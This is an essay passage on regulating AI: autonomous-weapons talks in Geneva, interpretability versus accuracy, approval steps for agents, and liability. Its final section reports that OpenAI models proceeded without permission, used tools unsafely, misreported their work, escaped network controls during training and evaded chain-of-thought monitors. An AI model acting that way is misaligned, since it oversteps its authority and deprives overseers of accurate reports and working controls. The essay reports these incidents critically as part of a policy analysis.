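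Ukraine, which is at war and has strong reasons to want effective weapons, supported keeping the references to predictability and reliability. Its delegate called the wording "ordinary common sense" because any responsible user would want a weapon to have both.

### What survived on 4 September

On 3 September, the day before the talks ended, the chair presented a compromise draft. Chile complained, according to the United Nations transcript of that session, that the draft no longer treated explainability on a par with predictability, reliability and traceability. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final text did not mention any of the four. Human Rights Watch blamed certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening provisions that had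 wide support.

The report kept a limited form of comprehensibility. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the chair's summary of the report at a preparatory meeting the following week. He said its risk-reduction measures rested on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. This requirement is close to what the United States had proposed, and means a commander must know what the weapon is likely to do, but not how its software works.

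The report also requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that attacks comply with the law. Earlier drafts said "human judgement and control". Israel supported the change because the old phrase might have suggested that a person had to keep controlling the weapon while it operated. Under the new wording, a state can more easily argue that it exercised control through the weapon's design and the limits it set before launch.

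At the preparatory meeting, France listed several things that the report still lacked:

- limits on a system's ability to modify its own mission
- legal reviews of weapons that someone has modified
- technical details of testing
- practical arrangements for accountability

The first omission may be more serious than the loss of the four words, because a commander can't rely on limits that the weapon can change. It also seems to have come very late. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey put on record how it interpreted a paragraph on mission parameters only hours before adoption. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

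It is less clear whether the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects was kept. France mentioned "clear prohibitions" in the report, and Human Rights Watch mentioned restrictions on systems that can't comply with humanitarian law, but neither said whether these included the ban. Such a weapon may be unlawful anyway under the existing rules on indiscriminate attacks, but an explicit ban would have made it easier to ask a government for the evidence behind its forecast of the weapon's effects.

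Removing "traceability" from the draft mainly affects accountability. The report keeps measures on responsibility, and states had long agreed that machines can't be responsible in place of people. But Turkey argued that the law on individual criminal responsibility was unsettled when a weapon had selected and attacked a target on its own. The chair replied that this was why the draft had included words such as "traceability". Without records of what the drone detected and which limits its commander had set, a court might be unable to tell a reckless order from a technical fault.

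The group agreed on a definition after years of failing to do so. The chair explained that it depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended, so a state can't escape the rules by declaring that its drone has another main purpose. He also distinguished a specific group of targets that the attackers have chosen, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the weapon chooses. A drone that attacks any launcher it finds in an area clearly falls under the definition, but one sent to destroy a column that its operators have already identified may not.

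### The Pentagon's own rules

The United States already requires of its own forces some of what it resisted in Geneva. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Like the UN drafts, it relies heavily on testing and operating limits. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or receive further instructions before continuing.

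The 2023 version also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, and applies the Pentagon's AI principles, which include that systems be "traceable" and "reliable". Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need. The directive doesn't prohibit weapons that select human targets.

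These rules are in some respects more detailed than the Geneva text, so the United States can't be objecting to the four words simply because the conditions are impossible to meet. The directive and a treaty differ mainly in who can hold the United States to account. Under the directive, the Pentagon answers mostly to its own officials and can change the rules whenever it likes. A treaty would entitle other governments to ask whether the United States had kept its promises, and would commit Russia and China to the same rules if they joined.

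### The compromise of November 2026

States had to decide what to do with the report at a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding treaty, of which 70 were parties to the convention and could take part in its decisions. Those 70 were a majority of the 128 parties, but the convention makes decisions by consensus.

Supporters argued that existing law was too general. Austria warned that differing national interpretations could undermine it, and wanted a protocol that distinguished acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. In a joint statement with two other groups, Human Rights Watch (2026) added that such weapons could erode accountability for unlawful killings and were already entering use.

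In addition to requiring predictable effects, the ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus that carries troops in the morning can be a lawful target, but by the afternoon it may be carrying civilians again, and a drone that recognises only the bus could not detect the change. A tank is much less likely to change its status during a patrol, so this limit also makes a weapon's effects easier to predict without explaining its software.

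Russia said at the preparatory meeting that humanitarian law already applied fully to these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions. It accepted that people must control them, but wanted each state to choose how. It also argued that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm of war. They may, for instance if a drone identifies targets more accurately than a frightened soldier would. But governments would need reliable tests and records of actual attacks to know, and Russia had objected to wording that would have encouraged both.

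The United States called the September report a major success. It wanted the group to spend more time explaining how existing law applies, and wanted states to voluntarily share how they implement it. Both countries opposed a binding agreement in November, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

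The group of experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Anews reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the way to a treaty was "still open", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. In October, 163 states had supported a UN General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations. The General Assembly can adopt such resolutions by majority vote, but in Geneva a single government can block a protocol. If the United States or Russia does so, supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as others did for anti-personnel mines, but it would not bind countries that did not join.

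## What is given up by demanding comprehensible and predictable systems?

Russia argued in Geneva that autonomous weapons could make war less harmful. If so, a rule that kept armies from using them would lead to more deaths. Strict conditions on civilian software can also do harm, because people lose the benefits of any system that a regulator keeps off the market. A hospital might make less accurate diagnoses, for instance, or office staff might spend hours on work an agent could have done. These losses range from large to negligible.

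### Accuracy on tables of data

In "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman claimed that accurate prediction generally requires complex methods that people can't easily interpret. He compared a decision tree, which anyone can read as a series of yes-or-no questions, with his own method, a random forest, which takes the majority prediction of many such trees. A single tree misclassified 17.1 percent of handwritten digits, and a forest only 6.2 percent. But in identifying diabetes from a few medical measurements, the tree was wrong in 25.3 percent of cases and the forest in 24.2 percent, so using the readable model sacrificed very little accuracy.

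Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of convictions. In her best-known example, a model with three rules is about as accurate as COMPAS, the risk tool in the *Loomis* case. The model predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences.

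A defendant could check those rules in seconds, whereas COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff mistype 1 percent of them, the chance that a form contains at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 percent. But both models are wrong about a third of the time, and their equal accuracy may mostly reflect how hard crime is to predict by any method.

Rudin also argues that a readable model can end up more accurate. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 percent. The researchers gained much more by reading their models, noticing mistakes in the data and false assumptions about it, and trying again.

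*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested the trade-off between accuracy and comprehensibility on two public policy problems: predicting which Portuguese pupils would fail their final year and which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000. In both cases, the best opaque model beat the best simple one by less than one percentage point.

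However, tax assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses, so they cared about accuracy among the houses that the model ranked highest. By that measure, the opaque model was right 85 percent of the time and the best simple model 78 percent. With about 21,600 houses in the data, the opaque model would pick roughly 380 more houses correctly. For the pupils, the same measure showed no difference. A government that wants to know how much accuracy it would lose by demanding a comprehensible model therefore has to measure the loss for its own task and budget.

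Bell and colleagues also asked 336 people who worked in education or property to predict a model's output for one case and to name its most important input. People did no worse with the opaque models than with the simple ones, and found the simple ones more confusing, perhaps because they had to read a formula or a diagram as well. This suggests that a simple type of model isn't always easier to use. But neither task tested whether people could notice that a model was wrong, which is what an overseer most needs to do.

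### Letters and photographs

People have already chosen meaningful columns for the data in a table, whereas a photograph of a kettle consists of millions of numbers, none of which shows by itself that the kettle is cracked. Rudin accepts that neural networks brought major gains in computer vision, though she thinks designers can build some interpretability into them without losing accuracy. For example, her research group has designed a network that identifies a bird by highlighting parts of the photograph that resemble parts of its training pictures.

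The gap is wider with language. Nobody knows how to write a readable model that can follow an angry letter, look up the order and draft a reply. The retailer must choose between an opaque system that can do this and a readable one that can't, so a one-percentage-point difference on house prices is hardly relevant. Babic and Cohen (2023) argue that an interpretable system may be less accurate, in medicine and elsewhere. They would rather have people face that trade-off openly than rely on explanations produced afterwards, which they call "fool's gold".

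The retailer could give up less by having a language model read the letter and photograph and fill in a short form, then using the points rule to decide the claim. A clerk could compare the form with the letter in a few seconds, and anyone could add up the points again. The retailer would still lose any information that the form has no field for.

### How much is speed worth?

A system is slower if it has to wait for a person to understand it. This matters in securities trading, where Knight Capital's faulty software lost more than $460 million in roughly 45 minutes, or about $170,000 a second. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the software made more than four million trades while handling 212 customer orders. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but nothing stopped the trading when the account passed that limit. An automatic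 stop at the limit would have ended the episode early.

The EU's rules for algorithmic trading, in force since 2018, rely heavily on barriers of this kind. A firm must test an algorithm away from the live market and cap the size and number of its orders when first releasing it. Software must check the price and size of every order before it leaves the firm. The firm also needs a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders. Its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds, in which time a firm losing money at Knight's rate would lose about $850,000.

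Compliance staff must understand, at least in general terms, how the algorithms work, but no one has to explain individual trades. Because testing happens before trading starts and the order checks are automatic, a firm can meet these requirements and still trade in a fraction of a second. A rule that required a person to understand each order would end high-speed trading.

It is unclear how much investors would lose if trading were slower. Fast firms that constantly offer to buy and sell make it cheaper for everyone else to trade. But "Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) found that about a fifth of trading volume in London Stock Exchange data came from races to exploit outdated prices, typically decided within 5 to 10 millionths of a second. It estimated that ending these races would reduce other investors' trading costs by 17 percent.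 Speed of this kind mostly benefits whoever wins the race. By contrast, a rule that delayed a car's emergency braking by one second could kill someone, because a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 14 metres in that time.

### An agent that always asks

Much of an agent's value comes from steps its user would not have thought of. If the user could foresee every step, someone could write those steps down as an ordinary program. In 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that it estimated a human player would have a one in 10,000 chance of choosing. Commentators suspected a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win. The surprise was harmless because a Go program can only place stones on a board. An agent with a company's passwords could surprise people in many more ways, including harmful ones.

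Asking permission makes an agent more predictable but uses its user's time. Suppose a job would take an employee three hours, and an agent can do it in 60 steps. If the employee spends two minutes approving each step, the approvals take two hours, so the agent saves only one hour. If only four of the steps are hard to undo and the employee approves just those, approving them takes eight minutes.

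OpenAI's advice for its GPT-6.2 Astra model follows this second approach. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, developers should tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them, and keep working. It should ask before taking destructive or irreversible actions, or when the scope of the task changes substantially. While it waits for an answer, it can continue any work that doesn't depend on it. This gives up little usefulness, but only if the agent correctly recognises which actions are irreversible, including technically simple ones such as sending an email.

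### Gaming, paperwork and rivals

People who understand a rule can exploit it. *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability* (New and Castro, 2018) describes how website owners filled their pages with hidden text to rise in Google's search results. Google now weighs hundreds of factors, and New and Castro fear that forcing it to disclose them would bring the problem back. Their report comes from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes broad regulation of algorithms.

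The refund rule would be even easier to exploit. It has three weights and a starting value, so a fraudster who saw the exact scores of four suitably different claims could work out the whole rule by solving four equations. Telling customers only which factor mattered most would reveal much less. The harm also depends on whether people can fake the input. A customer can fake a photograph, but a borrower who learns that debt lowers her score can pay it off, which is what the lender wants. If gaming is a serious risk, the company can disclose the rule privately to a regulator.

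Compliance also costs money. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that meeting the AI Act's requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. The study behind these figures put the cost of setting up a quality management system from scratch at up to €330,000. At that price, a company with 20 such products would pay €16,500 per product, while a start-up with one product would pay nearly twice what the product is worth. The Center for Data Innovation claimed that the act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. The researchers behind the study replied that this exaggerated their numbers, partly because many companies already do some of the required work.

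Companies and governments also worry that rivals will overtake them while they test their systems. New and Castro credit light regulation for the success of American internet companies, and predict that the GDPR will leave Europe behind in AI. It is hard to establish that light regulation caused this success, because America also had more venture capital and a large market with one main language.

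Competition weakens voluntary restraint. A developer that spends an extra month on testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. If a rule requires every developer to do the same testing, customers can't avoid the delay by switching, so each company can lose less business than it would by acting alone. Such rules are much harder for states to agree on with each other, as the weapons negotiations showed.

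Hurrying can also do harm. Knight installed new code to be ready for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on 1 August 2012, and its software failed that day. The company needed rescue financing within a week and lost its independence the following year.

### When the less accurate system wins

Since people may correct a system's mistakes, the more accurate system doesn't always produce the better decisions. Suppose an opaque system errs in 2 percent of cases, and reviewers catch 10 percent of its errors. A comprehensible one errs in 3 percent of cases, but reviewers catch 60 percent of them:

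opaque: 2% × (1 − 0.10) = 1.8%
comprehensible: 3% × (1 − 0.60) = 1.2%

Let *e* be a system's error rate and *q* the share of its errors that reviewers catch. The comprehensible system (2) leaves fewer errors than the opaque one (1) when

e₂(1 − q₂) < e₁(1 − q₁)

With these error rates, reviewers have to catch more than 40 percent of the comprehensible system's errors to bring its error rate below the other system's 1.8 percent, because 3% × 0.6 = 1.8%. They may not catch that many. In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see the model's weights were worse at noticing its mistake. Reviewers may also overrule correct decisions. If they catch 60 percent of the comprehensible system's errors but wrongly reverse 1 percent of its correct decisions, its error rate is 1.2% + 0.97% = 2.17%, which is worse than 1.8%. Before choosing a system, a deployer can estimate both rates by testing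 reviewers on cases with planted errors.

Some errors also do more harm than others, and reviewers have to be paid. If *L* is the average harm from an error that gets through, and *r* the cost of review per case, the total cost per case is

e(1 − q)L + r

Suppose it costs €0.10 to review each of the opaque system's decisions, which reviewers skim, and €0.90 to review each of the comprehensible system's, because checking its reasons takes longer.

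| Harm per uncaught error | Opaque system, cost per case | Comprehensible system, cost per case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €50 | €0.90 + €0.10 = €1.00 | €0.60 + €0.90 = €1.50 |
| €133 | €2.40 + €0.10 = €2.50 | €1.60 + €0.90 = €2.50 |
| €1,000 | €18.00 + €0.10 = €18.10 | €12.00 + €0.90 = €12.90 |

The ranking reverses at about €133, so the retailer should choose the opaque system for a cheap kettle and the comprehensible one for a decision about someone's rent. The two systems may also make different kinds of mistake. Ignoring review costs, the comprehensible system loses its advantage if its uncaught errors are on average more than one and a half times as harmful as the opaque system's.

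If nobody reviews individual decisions, as with many autonomous systems, the comprehensible system gets 3 percent of cases wrong and the opaque one 2 percent. Comprehensibility can then help only if engineers use it to improve the system, as Rudin's colleagues did with the electrical grid. If they remove a fifth of the remaining errors each month, the error rate falls to 3% × 0.8² = 1.92% after two months, below the opaque system's 2 percent. Engineers can also improve opaque systems by retraining them on their failures, but they will find it harder to tell whether retraining has removed a fault or shifted it to other cases.

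### Explain it or answer for it

In April 2018, a committee of Britain's House of Lords said in "AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?" that it was unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of neural networks. New and Castro report that France's digital minister similarly said the government should not use an algorithm whose decisions it can't explain. In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council ruled that officials may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control and approval.

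Taken literally, the Lords' condition would keep language models out of hiring, lending and welfare decisions, because nobody can fully explain what these models do. It would not have excluded Robodebt, which used arithmetic simple enough for anyone to explain.

New and Castro would instead hold companies accountable for outcomes. They define algorithmic accountability as having controls that let the *operator* (their term for the deployer) verify that an algorithm works as intended and correct harmful results. If an algorithm caused harm, a regulator would ask whether the operator had intended it or been negligent. An operator that had tested its system and fixed problems promptly would face little or no penalty. New and Castro object that a general duty to explain algorithms would in effect require companies to use less accurate AI, or ban AI where accuracy is essential. One of their examples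 is Deep Patient, which was trained on the records of 700,000 hospital patients and predicted diseases better than other methods, although its developers couldn't say how.

New and Castro expect market forces to prevent most harm, because a bank that misjudges borrowers loses money. This works better for bad loans than for wrongly refused ones, because a bank sees every loan that goes unpaid but never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. It can be unfair to them for years without noticing. New and Castro concede that incentives are weak in criminal justice, where the court system suffers little from an unfair parole decision, and they support transparency there.

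Stapp (2018) agrees with them in *Whither Algorithmic Accountability?*, a commentary for the Niskanen Center, another American think tank. But Stapp sorts algorithms by complexity and by the importance of their decisions. Unimportant decisions would need no new rules. For an important decision by a simple algorithm, some explanation might be worthwhile. For an important decision by a complex one, Stapp suggests that regulators might require error analysis, measures of confidence, or proof that the company followed the same procedure for everyone.

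The Lords committee and Stapp therefore disagree about complex systems that make important decisions. The committee would delay them until they can be explained, while Stapp would accept evidence about their errors. He points out that human drivers caused more than 37,000 deaths in the United States in 2016, and asks whether driverless cars must be perfect or just safer than that. If they did all the driving and were 10 percent safer, a year's delay would mean about 3,700 more deaths. The first few thousand cars would prevent far fewer, and showing that they are safer takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. So holding companies responsible for outcomes reduces the need for comprehensibility, but it still depends on predictability and on records good enough to show that the algorithm caused the harm.

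Both think tanks would focus on operators because operators decide how to use an algorithm. That made more sense for the algorithms of 2018 than it does for AI agents, since a retailer that rents a language model can restrict it or stop using it but can't repair it.

### A double standard?

Stapp also quotes the investor Vijay Pande's remark that human intelligence has always been a black box. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues developed this objection in "Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?" (2019). When a judge explains a sentence, we accept reasons stated in terms of beliefs and aims, and don't ask for an account of her brain activity. They argue that demanding more of a machine is unfair, especially as people's explanations are often unreliable.

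Psychologists have good evidence that people can be unaware of what influences their choices. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and 12 percent the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when asked. Similarly, language models sometimes use a hint to reach an answer but leave it out of their written reasoning.

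One reply is that a fault in software spreads further. If one of a retailer's 100 clerks distrusts customers from a certain district, about 1 percent of that district's claims suffer. If the agent has the same fault, all of the district's claims suffer. We also have other ways to control people, as the comparison with employees showed. "Algorithmic and Human Decision Making: For a Double Standard of Transparency" (2022), by Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, defends a higher standard for algorithms in some situations.

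Software is also easier to test than people are. To show that American employers preferred applicants with white-sounding names, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan had to send out nearly 5,000 invented CVs. An auditor with access to a hiring tool could run such a test in an afternoon. It is reasonable to demand this of software and not of people because it takes much less work.

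But the objection does succeed against a rule that lets a company escape scrutiny by having a person make the same decision. New and Castro make this complaint about the GDPR. American credit law avoids the problem by covering decisions made by both people and algorithms. Zerilli and colleagues are also right that systems replacing humans should not have to give explanations that no human could. It would be fairer to compare how many serious mistakes people and systems make, and how well others can discover and correct them.

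### GPT-6.1 Astra and the alternatives to refusal

When a system falls short, a regulator or company can do several things besides banning it:

| Response | What people give up | When it works badly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse to use the system | Everything it would have done | The people or software used instead make worse mistakes |
| Narrow its operating limits | Its use outside those limits | The system can get around them |
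| Release it in stages | Time, and the benefit to everyone who has to wait | Early users differ from later ones, or the harm appears slowly |
| Accept opacity but strengthen liability | Prevention of some harms | Money can't repair the harm, or the company can't pay |

A staged release limits the damage while the deployer is still learning how the system behaves. Suppose a retailer gives a new agent 1 percent of its 50,000 daily refund claims, and the agent wrongly refuses one in 200. Two or three customers a day are then wrongly refused, instead of 250. Liability would also suit refunds, since the retailer can repay the money. Where the risk is a hacked hospital database, it makes more sense to limit what the system can do or refuse to deploy it.

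In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had done in internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

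The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that, according to Jain, it is still difficult to get an agent to push through obstacles without leaving its permitted scope. An agent may treat a missing permission like any other obstacle, so training it to persist can also train it to overstep. OpenAI did not need to understand the cause to decide against release, and planned to investigate it afterwards.

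OpenAI also tightened the limits on its own research. On 20 September, a different model got through a gap in the network controls during training and reached a public chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. OpenAI paused similar work and resumed training on 1 October without internet access, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Models trained this way presumably get less practice at the online work that customers want from them. The barrier may have gaps too, since METR and Redwood Research reported finding several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

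The delay was short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, days before Anthropic's stock market debut. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the two companies as in a "heated battle" for business customers, although both had said it would make sense to pace development. OpenAI planned to limit access to a version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests to a small, separately approved group.

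The new model still has some of the old faults. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported its work. It was also better at evading monitors of its chain of thought in some tests, and showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra doesn't show how far OpenAI corrected the faults in the version it had shelved. If the retailer used such a model, the agent might report that it had processed all of the day's refunds without mentioning that the bank had rejected a dozen of them.
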